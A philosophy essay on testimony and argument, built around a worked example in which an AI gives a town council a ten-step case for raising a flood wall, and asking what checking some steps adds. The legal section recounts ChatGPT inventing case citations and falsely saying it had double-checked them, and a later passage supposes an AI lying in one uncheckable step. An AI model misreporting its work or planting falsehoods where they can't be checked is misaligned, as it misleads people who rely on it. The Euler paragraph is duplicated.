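# Partially checkable arguments and whether they justify more than bare testimony

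## Testimony, argument and the steps a listener can check

Philosophers usually divide learning from others into testimony, where the listener takes the speaker's word for a claim, and argument, where the listener accepts a conclusion because the speaker's reasons for it hold up. A partially checkable argument fits neither description well, because the listener can verify some of its premises or inferences but not the rest. Doctors, engineers and lawyers give such arguments every day to people without their training, and AI systems now give them on almost any subject. The dispute is over whether the listener gains reasons of their own for the conclusion or is still trusting the source (the person or AI that offered the argument), despite having verified a few facts.

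A constructed case shows where the difficulty lies. A town council asks an AI whether its flood wall is high enough. The AI answers that the council should raise the wall by 40 cm, and it gives ten steps:

1. The town's river gauge has a 60-year register of yearly peaks, the largest of them a flow of 340 cubic metres per second.
2. The crest of the wall stands 5.20 m above the gauge's zero mark, according to the last survey.
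3. The regional building rule requires a crest at least 30 cm above the level of the "1% flood", the flood with a 1% chance of coming in any given year.
4. The worst flood in the register, in 1968, reached 15.6 feet on the gauge.
5. 15.6 feet is 4.75 m.
6. 5.15 m (from step 8) plus 0.15 m (from step 9) plus 0.30 m (from step 3), less the wall's 5.20 m, comes to 0.40 m.
7. A generalised extreme value distribution, a curve that statisticians use for rare events, fits the 60 peaks and puts the 1% flood at 410 cubic metres per second.
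8. A computer model of the river turns that flow into a level of 5.15 m at the wall.
9. New housing and drainage upstream will add 15 cm over the life of the wall.
10. Nothing else bears on how high the wall needs to be.

The council can check steps 1 to 6 in an afternoon, but nobody on it can check steps 7 to 10. For the first six, the register is in the town archive, the survey is in the works department, the rule is public, a brass plate on the old mill marks the 1968 flood, and the rest needs only a pocket calculator.

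The six steps out of ten that the council can check establish less than their number suggests. The worst flood on record stopped 45 cm short of the crest. If that were the 1% flood, the wall would already meet the rule with 15 cm to spare. Every reason for thinking the wall is too low comes from steps 7 to 9. Even step 6, whose arithmetic is correct, takes two of its four numbers from steps the council can't check.

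### Bare testimony and argument

Bare testimony is a source's statement that something is so, with no supporting argument. The council would have had only bare testimony if the AI had written "raise the wall by 40 cm" and stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) narrows the topic to core cases in which a stranger with no special expertise says one sentence, in a setting where people talk mainly to inform each other. For example, a driver asks for a petrol station and a passer-by tells her to turn right at the next corner. Nobody expects him to add how he knows. The limit of one sentence excludes the support that several statements can give one another when they fit together. The AI's ten steps have that support, but it is worth little by itself when all ten come from one source, which could have made them fit.

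Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, distinguishes argument from testimony by what the listener's new belief rests on. With testimony, the listener judges the informant reliable and need not inspect the informant's grounds, whereas with argument, the belief is justified by the listener's own endorsement of the premises and of their support for the conclusion. A listener who asks "why?" has already moved beyond pure testimony. Whether a text has the form of an argument is therefore a separate matter from whether somebody's belief rests on argument. For example, a councillor who reads all ten steps of an argument and believes them because the AI wrote them is relying on testimony.

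Dutilh Novaes goes on to argue that trust matters in argument too, because people are wary of engaging at all with someone they distrust. Steps 7 to 10 call for a different kind of trust, one that stands in for a premise. The council may adjust that trust according to what it knows of the AI's record. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) says people ordinarily handle what AI systems say in this way, verifying where they can and calibrating their trust where they can't. It adds that calibrated trust "is still trust in testimony". That seems right, since the council would still be relying on the river model even if it judged well how much to rely on it.

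So the council's belief about the 40 cm would have a mixed basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* allows for mixed beliefs, for example those that are partly testimonial and partly perceptual, but discusses only pure cases in the hope that they will help explain the mixed ones.

Philosophers disagree even about what bare testimony justifies. Suppose a stranger says she grew up in Spokane, and the listener has no evidence about her honesty. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, uses this example to introduce Tyler Burge's acceptance principle, on which a person may accept whatever someone presents as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. Thomas Reid held a similar view in the eighteenth century. The opposing view, which goes back to David Hume, requires positive reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia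 of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates it, the hearer needs grounds for thinking the testimony reliable, those grounds must not ultimately come from testimony, and there must be no undefeated evidence against what the speaker says. Critics reply that small children would then learn nothing from their parents, and that a traveller couldn't believe a local about the way to the hotel. Critics of the acceptance principle say it permits gullibility, since it seems to license belief in an anonymous blogger, or in a notebook, apparently in English, that a passer-by has seen aliens drop. Some hybrid views require reasons from adults but not from children, while others require weak reasons from the hearer and actual reliability from the speaker.

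The council does not need to settle this question, because evidence about the speaker changes the listener's overall justification on either view, as Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts*. He imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a person outside describes the passing traffic. The listener may well start out entitled to believe the description, but his justification weakens when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

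The use of an AI as the example raises a further doubt, because an AI may not be the sort of thing that can testify. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that trust in a human speaker presupposes knowledge and sincerity, that both require beliefs, and that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. Other writers he cites speak of "quasi-testimony". The doubt has some force against Burge's defence of the acceptance principle, which, as Graham reconstructs it, starts from the premise that an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source. Anyone who shares Magnus's view of chatbots will reject that premise. The doubt has much less force against the definition of bare testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey recognises a kind of testimony that depends on whether the hearer reasonably takes a communication to convey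 information, whatever the speaker intended. Magnus also grants that a chatbot's user is in much the same position as the reader of an unknown website, who has no relationship with the source of a claim but will still either believe it or not.

### Goldman's distinctions

Goldman considers a layperson, whom he calls a novice, listening to two experts who disagree. He sorts the statements in their arguments to find out whether those arguments can help the novice choose between them. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice can't judge their truth from personal knowledge. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to judge their truth, either when the expert makes them or later. In a footnote, Goldman divides esoteric statements into two kinds. A statement is semantically esoteric if the novice can't assess it because he doesn't understand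 it, usually because he lacks the technical vocabulary. It is epistemically esoteric if he understands it but still can't tell whether it is true. Every councillor understands the sentence about new housing and drainage upstream, but some may not understand the one about a generalised extreme value distribution.

Later in the paper, Goldman explains that a statement is esoteric only relative to a standpoint, and that standpoints change. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. It was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only guess whether it was true, but it will be exoteric for anyone in the street in Santa Fe on that day.

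Some of the steps will become easier for the council to check with time in this way. In thirty years any councillor will be able to see how much building went on upstream, but not how many centimetres it added to a flood. Step 7 will stay almost as hard to check. Even if the AI has the 1% flood exactly right, the chance that no such flood comes in thirty years is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the council would learn very little from three decades without one. One big flood wouldn't settle the matter either. Anyone can check a predicted eclipse on the day, but a claim about how often rare things happen can stay esoteric for longer than the wall will stand.

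An argument can justify belief in its conclusion directly or indirectly. In direct argumentative justification, a hearer becomes justified in believing the conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and that they strongly support it. The speaker may have helped by pointing out the premises, but the hearer now has access to the whole justification. Indirect justification relies on what the hearer can infer about the speaker. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence her opponent brings, while the opponent never manages to rebut hers. A novice listening can't tell whether any of the rebuttals is sound, but he can infer that superior expertise best explains her performance, and then that the better expert is more likely to have endorsed a true conclusion. Both inferences are about the experts, whereas any explanatory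 reasoning in direct justification would be about the subject under debate.

Goldman built this second route as an answer to John Hardwig, who had called the layperson's reliance on experts blind. Hardwig was right that the novice lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion. Goldman's reply is that the novice may have reasons of a different kind, namely reasons for believing that the expert has good reasons. He doesn't oversell them. Quickness and polish in debate are tenuous signs, he warns, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. (His remaining signs of expertise, such as credentials and track record, concern the source and not the argument.)

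His definitions fit the flood wall only after some adjustment. The council hears only one source, so it can't learn anything from a rival's failure to reply, and any indirect justification has to come from how the AI argued. The council can't have direct justification for the whole conclusion, because that would require direct justification for every premise and for the support between them. But it can use steps 2, 3 and 6 to confirm, without taking anyone's word, that if the 1% flood would stand at 5.30 m, the wall is 40 cm too low. A single check can also provide both kinds of justification. When the clerk finds that the crest height matches the survey to the centimetre, the council has direct justification for step 2 and, if it treats the match as a sign of care, a little indirect justification for step 8.

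### Grades of checkability

The two categories "esoteric" and "exoteric" don't fit ten such different steps well. It helps to ask three questions about each step: what there is to check, what prevents the listener from checking it if they can't, and whether checking it takes less work than finding it.

The main things to check in an argument are whether its premises are true, whether its inferences are sound, and whether it is complete. These correspond to handicaps that Goldman lists for the novice, who lacks some or all of the expert's premises, is badly placed to judge whether they support the conclusion, and doesn't know most of the facts that might defeat the argument. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for research papers. A reader has to find the central claims and the evidence for each, recover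 unstated assumptions, check that the claimed support holds, judge whether the method suits the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions. Unstated assumptions are awkward to check because the reader must first supply the missing premise.

Completeness needs its own heading because new information can undermine the case for raising the wall by 40 cm, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever anyone adds to the premises. Suppose the water authority has approved a reservoir upstream that will hold back the largest floods. Steps 1 to 8 can all still be true, but there is no longer a reason to raise the wall.

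The remedy depends on why the listener can't check a step. If the listener doesn't understand the step, explanation may help. If the listener understands it but has no evidence, explanation won't help and someone has to gather evidence, which nobody can do yet for a claim about the future. Effort is a third obstacle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a check may be informative in principle but hard for a person to carry out, and that splitting a review into smaller checks makes each one easier but adds new sources of error. Lastly, some checks require a tool. The councillors could buy river-modelling software, but they would then take on the tasks listed in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026): operating the tool correctly, interpreting its output and trusting whoever implemented it. Even a formal proof checker only compares a solution with a specification,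 and the specification may be wrong, which is a problem of statement fidelity. A listener who uses a tool therefore has to trust the tool instead of the source's word, which is a real gain if the tool is independent of the source and no gain if the source supplied it.

The hope is that checking a solution takes less work than finding one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason: finding a solution means searching a large space of possibilities, while checking means testing a single candidate. Sudoku is the favourite example. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) groups it with 3SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of short conditions. General methods for solving either problem take time that grows exponentially with its size, while the time needed to check a finished answer grows only polynomially.

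There is some evidence that the advantage extends to reasoning that nobody can check so mechanically. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to hard mathematical problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. Human annotators marked the same steps. All three models agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right. But a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right, so only the margin above that share reflects skill at checking.

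Checking isn't always easier than solving. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) describes tasks where checking takes almost as much effort as solving, and others where it takes more. Writing a program may be fairly straightforward, while showing that it has no security holes can require a full audit. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) similarly claims that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. A river model is many times larger than that script. An outside engineer could review the model for a day and judge it sensible, but this would be the approximate kind of verification that *Rubric Curriculum RL* contrasts with an exact check. Such a review raises the expected quality of the models that pass but doesn't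 guarantee that any of them is correct.

The ten steps then fall out as follows.

| Step | What there is to check | Within the council's reach? | Checking compared with finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gauge register | Truth of a premise | Yes, in the archive | About equal: both mean reading the register |
| 2. Crest height | Truth of a premise | Yes, in the survey report | Cheaper: one figure against a day's surveying |
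| 3. Building rule | Truth of a premise (the wording) | Yes, in the public text | Cheaper: one clause against a search of the code |
| 4. The 1968 flood | Truth of a premise | Yes, from the plate and the register | Cheaper: a short walk to the mill |
| 5. Feet to metres | Inference | Yes | Equal: the check repeats the calculation |
| 6. The sum | Inference | Yes, though two inputs come from steps 8 and 9 | Equal: the check repeats the calculation |
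| 7. Fit for rare floods | Inference from 60 peaks to a rarer one | No: not understood, and it needs a tool | Equal for repeating the fit, dearer for judging the choice of curve |
| 8. River model | Inference, with many premises inside it | No: possible only with a tool | Dearer: the checker must reconstruct the modeller's choices |
| 9. Upstream changes | Truth of a premise about the future | No: no evidence yet | No exact check for now at any price |
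| 10. Nothing left out | Completeness | No: too costly | Far dearer: the claim takes one line, the check has no natural end |

The middle column depends on who sits on this council. With a retired hydrologist among its members, the council could check step 7 and perhaps step 8. The AI chose the number of rows. It could have divided the survey into five steps and combined the river model and the curve into one, and the council would then have verified ten of thirteen steps on the same evidence. So the share of steps that a listener can check measures very little unless we also know how much the conclusion depends on each step.

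### Three hard cases

A mathematician reading a proof may reach a line justified "by Lemma 4" of an earlier paper, where a lemma is an auxiliary result that someone else has proved. This citation involves three separate checks, which take different amounts of effort. Looking up whether the lemma exists and reads as quoted takes minutes. The reader has everything needed to infer whether its conditions hold in the new setting. Working through the lemma's own proof might take a week.

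This reader understands the lemma and could verify it but hasn't, so "esoteric" is the wrong word for that last check. Unlike a listener who can't check a step, one who skips a step she could check can't plead inability. For Lemma 4, the reader relies on its author, the referees, and the other mathematicians who have used it since, not on the word of whoever presents the new proof. Dutilh Novaes offers mathematical proof as the paradigm of sharing knowledge by argument, and mathematicians routinely cite lemmas.

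In law, the checks that matter most are harder than checking whether a cited case exists. In a notorious 2023 incident that Magnus recounts, two lawyers paid a fine for relying on judgments and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had double-checked, although it had no way of consulting a legal database. The lawyer could have discovered the invention at once by searching for the cases.

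The hard case is a legal argument in which every cited judgment is real and every quotation is exact. A client with no legal training can confirm all of that in an hour. He can't tell whether a quoted passage decided the case or was a passing remark, whether a higher court has since overruled it, whether the facts are close enough to his own, or how many judgments go the other way. The argument's strength therefore depends almost entirely on things he can't check, namely whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether relevant judgments have been left out.

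Legal language adds a problem that Goldman's footnote doesn't cover. Lawyers give technical senses to ordinary words, so the client may believe he understands a sentence when he doesn't. In a contract, for example, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange. He will then count a semantically esoteric statement among those he can assess, and assess it wrongly. The council runs the same risk at step 3. The clerk can confirm the wording of the building rule but miss an exemption for existing walls forty pages later, so the "yes" in that row of the table means only that the clerk can check the quotation, not that the clerk can tell whether the rule applies.

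At the opposite extreme stands the counterexample. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that nobody can make a fifth power by adding fewer than five fifth powers of positive whole numbers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of two, three or four other positive fifth powers. In 1966 Lander and Parkin published a counterexample: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Few people could have found those numbers, but anyone with a calculator can check that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The premise is arithmetic, and the inference is that one exception refutes a universal claim. The listener doesn't need to worry that evidence was left out, because no further fact could rescue the conjecture. It therefore makes no difference whether the numbers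 came from Lander and Parkin, an AI or a known liar.

In Goldman's example, a statement about an eclipse goes from esoteric to exoteric because time passes and people in Santa Fe can look up. The falsity of Euler's conjecture was esoteric for everybody until 1966, when it became exoteric for anyone who read a single line of print. In this case the source's own words moved the listener to a better standpoint, which is the most an argument can do for someone who doesn't trust its author. The council can hope for a similar check only if it shows that the AI is wrong. A resident who brings the approved plans for a reservoir refutes step 10 in five minutes, but no document of any length would confirm that step.

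## Whether one unchecked step turns an argument into testimony

A sceptic can grant that the council verified six of the AI's ten steps and still insist that it is taking the AI's word for the 40 cm. The reasoning behind this, the reducing argument, is short:

1. An argument gives a listener justification for its conclusion only if the listener has justification for every step the argument needs.
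2. Nothing justifies an unchecked step for the listener except the source's word.
3. So the listener's justification for the conclusion depends on the source's word.
4. A belief whose justification depends on a source's word is testimony.

If all this is right, one unchecked step leaves the council with no more than bare testimony.

Premise 1 is about the listener's justification because the source's own grounds may not help the listener. Goldman notes in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation* that a speaker's justification may not pass to every hearer. The AI may have excellent grounds for putting the river level at 5.15 m, but the council can't inspect them.

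### Hardwig on depending on experts

The best support for the reducing argument is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig starts from the many things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. His layperson, B, hasn't carried out expert A's inquiry and may never become competent to do so. B can't judge the merits of A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks B can still believe A rationally, because B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. But he holds that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself.

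He gives two arguments for this denial. First, when B discovers that A has evidence for a claim, the case for the claim gets no stronger. Second, a chain of people who cite one another must end with somebody who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a fact by finding out what other people believe about it.

The first argument seems to confuse the evidence that exists with the evidence that B has. When a doctor tells a patient that her mole is malignant, the laboratory slide is no more convincing than before, but the patient gains a reason to believe she has cancer, and it would be odd not to call that reason evidence. Philosophers remain divided on the point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). Some hold that a qualified expert's testimony is itself evidence, and others that the expert passes on knowledge, so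 that the hearer's kind of reason doesn't matter. Hardwig anticipates the dispute in a footnote, replying that most of his paper needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's. That claim is much harder to deny, and it is all the reducing argument requires.

Hardwig also shows that experts depend on each other in the same way. His example, a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, measured how often a beam of light produces a certain kind of short-lived particle. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

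Hardwig reduces such projects to a chain of five people. A knows that *m*, and B knows that *n*. C takes *m* from A and knows that if *m* is true, so is *o*. D takes *n* from B and *o* from C, and knows that if both are true, so is *p*. E takes *p* from D. Hardwig sees two possible answers to whether D or E knows that *p*, and each is the same for D as for E. Either they both know it "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community of five knows it.

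But D knows how *n* and *o* lead to *p*, while E has only heard the result. If B admits to a mistake about *n*, D can see that *p* has lost its support, whereas E will keep believing *p* until someone tells him not to. After its afternoon in the archive, the council is in D's position. It would have been in E's if the AI had given only the conclusion.

Goldman notes that when Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991, he first called trust in experts "at least partially blind" and then called it blind, without the qualifier. The reducing argument omits the same qualifier when it moves from "depends on the source's word" to "is testimony".

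### Steps the conclusion can do without

Premise 1 covers only the steps that an argument needs, and some arguments can lose a step. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives examples of convergent and linked support. One argument against the death penalty is that it violates human rights codes, can't be reversed after a mistake, deters no better than prison, and isn't needed to stop a murderer from killing again. These reasons are convergent, so if the one about deterrence fails, a reader can still weigh the other three. Linked premises support a conclusion only together. In Hitchcock's example, someone infers that Mars is lifeless from two premises: that living things would keep the planet's air from settling into a stable balance, and that the air has settled into one. Neither premise alone gives much reason to believe the conclusion. Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE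 Test of Linkage*, describes the common intuition that linked arguments are especially vulnerable to criticism of a single premise.

Philosophers disagree about how much support a listener loses when one convergent reason fails. Hitchcock reports a formula by Marcin Selinger that scores claims from 0 to 1, with 1/2 as neutral. Two separate arguments that would each give a claim 3/4 give it 7/8 together, so losing one lowers the score by 1/8. John Pollock doubted that separate arguments combine to make a claim stronger. In his view the claim is only as strong as its best argument, so it would stay at 3/4 after the loss.

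The AI's case for 40 cm is mostly linked. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, lists five tests for telling linked from convergent support, and two of them ask what happens when a premise is "suspended", meaning that nobody has proved it or knows it to be true. For a listener who sets aside the source's word, an unchecked step is a suspended premise. The results for the flood wall vary from step to step:

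- Without step 7, the size of the 1% flood, the river model has no flow to work on, and nothing remains of the case for raising the wall.
- Without step 8, the river model, the council has a flow in cubic metres per second but no level to compare with the wall.
- Without step 9, the 15 cm for new housing and drainage, the wall is still 25 cm too low.
- Without steps 4 and 5, the height of the 1968 flood, the recommendation doesn't change at all, because the final sum never uses that height.

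So the argument did not need two of the six steps that the council checked. The uneven results also illustrate Yu's complaint that such tests can classify the same argument differently depending on which premise they vary. The classification hardly matters for the reducing argument, because the council needs to know what would be left of the conclusion without each step, which it can calculate.

Hitchcock also warns that a listener who finds a premise questionable, such as step 9, shouldn't treat it as if it had never been part of the argument. If the council deletes step 9 and raises the wall by 25 cm, it in effect assumes that upstream building will add nothing to a flood. Nobody has claimed this, and it is probably false.

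Convergent support would give the council a reason that doesn't depend on the AI's hydrology. Suppose the AI had added that the town's insurer cuts premiums for any wall with a crest of 5.60 m, and that the insurer's letter is in the clerk's files. The council could then check the letter itself and have a reason for exactly 40 cm, even if it set step 7 aside. That reason would be about money rather than safety, and it might not justify the cost of the work.

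The council can also establish a weaker conclusion from the steps it has checked, which is that the wall breaks the rule if the 1% flood would rise above 4.90 m. That level is only 15 cm higher than the brass plate on the old mill, and a cautious councillor may find this weaker conclusion a good reason to pay for a proper study.

None of this refutes premise 1, because an argument that still works without a step didn't need that step. But it does mean the reducing argument applies only to steps that nothing else can replace. In the AI's recommendation of 40 cm as given, those still include steps 7, 8 and 9, along with the claim that nothing else matters.

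### Support from outside the source

Contrary to premise 2, an unchecked step often has more than the source's word behind it. The council can't inspect the river model in step 8, for example, but suppose the town's register records both the level and the flow for each yearly peak. In 1968 a flow of 340 cubic metres per second reached 4.75 m. Suppose the second-worst flood reached 4.37 m with a flow of 280. The extra 60 cubic metres per second then raised the river by 38 cm. At that rate, another 70, which would bring the flow to the AI's figure of 410, would add about 44 cm. The river would then reach 5.19 m, close to the model's 5.15 m.

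This check is crude, because a river that spills over its banks spreads across the fields and rises more slowly, so a straight line may mislead. But the check uses only the town's records, and it would have exposed a model that put the level at 6 m. So the council has some support for step 8, though it hasn't verified it.

Step 9 has a little support of this kind. Most adults know that rain runs off roofs and roads faster than off meadows, so they have reason to expect higher floods after building, but not to expect a rise of 15 cm in particular.

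Outside support for the flood curve in step 7 has to come mainly from other people. Mathematicians are often in the same position. According to *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014), only a proof can directly convince a mathematician that a theorem is true, but mathematicians often have no access to the proof and must use indirect grounds. In *The role of testimony in mathematics*, Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020) say that many mathematicians want several experts to report having checked a proof before they will build on its result without checking it themselves. They want several because experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each further report of "no errors" makes a substantial error less likely. The council could similarly ask the water authority and a university hydrologist for their own estimates of the 1% flood.

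Hardwig has a reply to this. He grants that he can check one expert by asking others, but says that he has then "only extended and refined this reliance". That is correct, and it suggests a better version of premise 2, on which nothing justifies an unchecked step except somebody's word. But the repaired argument has a weaker conclusion, because the council no longer depends on the AI in particular. If the AI invented its figure of 410, the hydrologist's estimate will probably differ. (It won't if the hydrologist asked the same AI.)

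Outside evidence has a limit, which Miller and Freiman explain in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* using a 2015 argument by Boaz Miller. Scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence, and their colleagues can't distinguish these announcements from well-founded ones. A colleague who believes a well-founded report gains knowledge, and one who believes a defective report doesn't, even though they have the same evidence about the speaker. So whether a colleague gains knowledge depends partly on the speaker. Likewise, the council's graph would look the same whether the AI had run a careful river model or made up a plausible number.

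This supports Hardwig's view that knowledge can depend on evidence that someone else has, but it doesn't make testimony a special case. A person who reads an accurate thermometer knows the temperature, but she may have the same evidence without knowing the temperature if the thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees. Philosophers who treat testimony and perception as analogous, as Graham does in *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, will expect both to depend on something the believer can't inspect from her position.

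### Depending on a word for part of a conclusion

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the reducing argument because "is testimony" can mean two things. It can mean that the belief rests at least partly on testimony, which is true of the council's belief but doesn't show that the six checks made no difference. To show that, the sceptic needs it to mean that the belief rests only on testimony, which doesn't follow from one unchecked step.

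Premise 4 would apply even to the steps that the council did check. The clerk confirmed the crest height by reading a survey report, which is the surveyor's word, and the register of floods is the word of sixty years of gauge readers. If any dependence on someone's word turned a belief into mere testimony, the council would have only testimony for steps 1 and 2. So would the surveyor, who relied on the maker of his instruments, and the 99 physicists would have only testimony for their own paper. Hardwig accepts something close to this when he says that an expert often takes the role of the layman within his own field. But there is an obvious difference between a physicist in the group that spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data and someone who read about the result in a newspaper. If we define "testimony" to cover both, we need another word for that difference.

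Trusting a source on one step is also a narrower commitment than trusting it on the conclusion. Miller and Freiman point out that people don't simply trust or distrust someone, but trust them on some matters and to some extent. A council that accepts step 7 relies on the AI's ability to fit a curve to 60 numbers, while one that accepts a bare recommendation of 40 cm also relies on the AI to have read the survey correctly, found the current building rule and added up properly. Any of these could go wrong separately. If the AI had misread a crest of 5.60 m as 5.20 m, the recommendation would be wrong even if the hydrology were correct, and the works department's check would catch the error.

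A narrow claim is also easier for someone else to check. The council can send the 60 peaks to a hydrologist and ask for an estimate of the 1% flood without mentioning the wall, the cost or the AI's answer.

Trusting even one step can still be risky. In a linked argument, a single false step leaves the conclusion unsupported, so an AI trying to get the wall raised needs to lie only once. The checks rule out some of the ways the recommendation could be wrong, and their value depends on how likely those errors were.

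Dutilh Novaes's observation that people are wary of arguing with anyone they distrust provides a different reason not to draw the line between argument and testimony wherever trust comes in. She criticizes a view she finds in John Stuart Mill, that people who hear objections to their views will examine those views and drop the ones that fail. In practice, she says, people often avoid those who disagree with them, or dismiss an unwelcome argument by discrediting whoever gave it. She draws on social exchange theory, which sociologists and social psychologists use to study trust as a basic part of exchanges between people, and applies it to the exchange of reasons. Her examples are vaccine hesitancy and politicians who attack the credibility of the news media. She also rejects some other writers' suggestion that good arguments can make up for a lack of trust.

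Her account fits the council well. Checking six steps takes an afternoon, and a councillor who thinks a building contractor set the AI up won't spend that long on it. So trust matters even for steps that anyone could verify, but only because it affects whether the councillor looks at the argument. Once the councillor has read the survey, her belief about the crest height rests on the survey, whatever led her to read it. Otherwise the counterexample to Euler's conjecture would be testimony for everyone who checked it with a calculator because the authors seemed serious. Dutilh Novaes notes that discussion works much better on problems with a single right answer within a given framework, such as mathematical ones, than on matters of judgement.

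### Relying on one's own memory

A person who works through a long proof alone also relies on steps she isn't checking at the moment. By line 200 she no longer has line 12 in mind and only remembers that it was correct. If relying on anything unchecked ruled out direct justification, her proof wouldn't give her any, and hardly anyone would have it for a result that takes more than a page to prove.

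René Descartes wrote in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, from the 1620s, that a long deduction gets its certainty, in a sense, from memory. His remedy was to run through the steps repeatedly, faster each time, until he hardly needed to rely on memory. That may work for a dozen steps, but it won't work for a 200-page proof.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), drew a more sceptical conclusion. He wrote that even the most expert mathematician does not fully trust a proof as soon as he finds it. His confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world accepts it. Hume thus put a mathematician's own rereading and other people's approval on a single scale. He also argued that our estimate of our own error rate is fallible too, as is our judgement of that estimate, and that these repeated doubts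 would leave us with no belief at all if we followed reason strictly. Zagzebski, in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2019), makes the less drastic point that people can check one of their own faculties only by using at least one of their own faculties.

Mathematicians' errors support the part of Hume's argument that concerns fallibility. Greiffenhagen, who writes about how mathematicians check proofs, mentions a 1935 survey by Maurice Lecat that identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. He also mentions Alfred Kempe's supposed proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians took eleven years to find the flaw in it.

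Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) gives an influential account of memory in proofs. According to Burge, when someone at line 200 relies on line 12, memory keeps that line available, together with whatever justification she had for it, without adding a premise such as "I remember that I proved line 12". He thinks testimony can do the same between two people. As Goldman quotes him, sense experience neither constitutes nor enhances the hearer's basic entitlement to accept what a speaker presents as true. If so, relying on the AI for step 7 may not differ in kind from relying on memory for line 12. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also finds one basic stance of trust, prior to any ability to form justified beliefs, that people can take towards each other and towards their own perception and thought.

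The usual reply is that other people may have a motive to deceive, such as profiting from a higher wall, while one's own memory has none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the speaker's ability to deceive first among the arguments for demanding more of beliefs based on testimony. The reply has some force, but memory and self-checking aren't neutral either. People tend to remember their own work as better than it was, and a mathematician who has spent two years on a theorem would much rather not find a gap in the proof. Experts also make plenty of mistakes without any wish to deceive.

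A motive to deceive matters mainly because it affects where the errors fall. A dishonest source will put the false number in a step that the reader can't recheck, while a slip of memory is no more likely to occur there than in any other step.

Apart from motives, the two cases also differ in what justification each party had to begin with. The reader of the proof once had justification for line 12, which her memory preserves, and she can regain it by going back over the line for an hour. The council never had any justification for step 7 beyond what the AI and others told it, so testimony would have to supply one. Burge himself, as Goldman notes, separates the justification a hearer has on his own account from whatever the speaker passes on, and the two cases differ in the first kind.

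According to Goldman, Richard Foley bases trust in others partly on justified trust in oneself and on the similarity of others to oneself. That may justify trusting a neighbour or a hydrologist, but it is harder to extend to an AI, which can do things no councillor can and makes mistakes no councillor would.

The comparison with memory shows that an argument can justify a conclusion even if the listener never has all of it in view and verified at once, but it doesn't show that a step accepted on someone else's word is as secure as one the listener once verified.

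### What the listener gains besides a higher probability

A partially checkable argument has some benefits even before the listener checks any of it. A council told only to "raise the wall by 40 cm" wouldn't know whether to ask a surveyor, a lawyer or a hydrologist for a second opinion. If it also has the ten steps behind that advice, and money for one outside review, it can see that the review should cover the flood curve and the river model.

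The council can also respond to news. If a new survey finds that the wall has sunk by 6 cm, the council can work out that it now needs 46 cm. If the planning authority refuses the housing upstream and nothing else will change the drainage, the figure drops to 25 cm. A council with bare testimony could only go back to the AI and ask again, assuming it realised that the news mattered. Hardwig holds that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good. That is reasonable when a councillor objects to the generalised extreme value distribution, but too strict when she has noticed that the wall is sinking, because she can see for herself how that affects the sum.

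Understanding is a further gain, which many philosophers distinguish from knowledge. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* observes that a patient can learn what is wrong with her from her doctor's word, but that when much is at stake people also want to understand why things are as they are. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) draws the distinction in ethics through the example of Eleanor, who comes to believe, on a reliable friend's word, that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but says she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why requires being able to follow someone's explanation, give it in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different.

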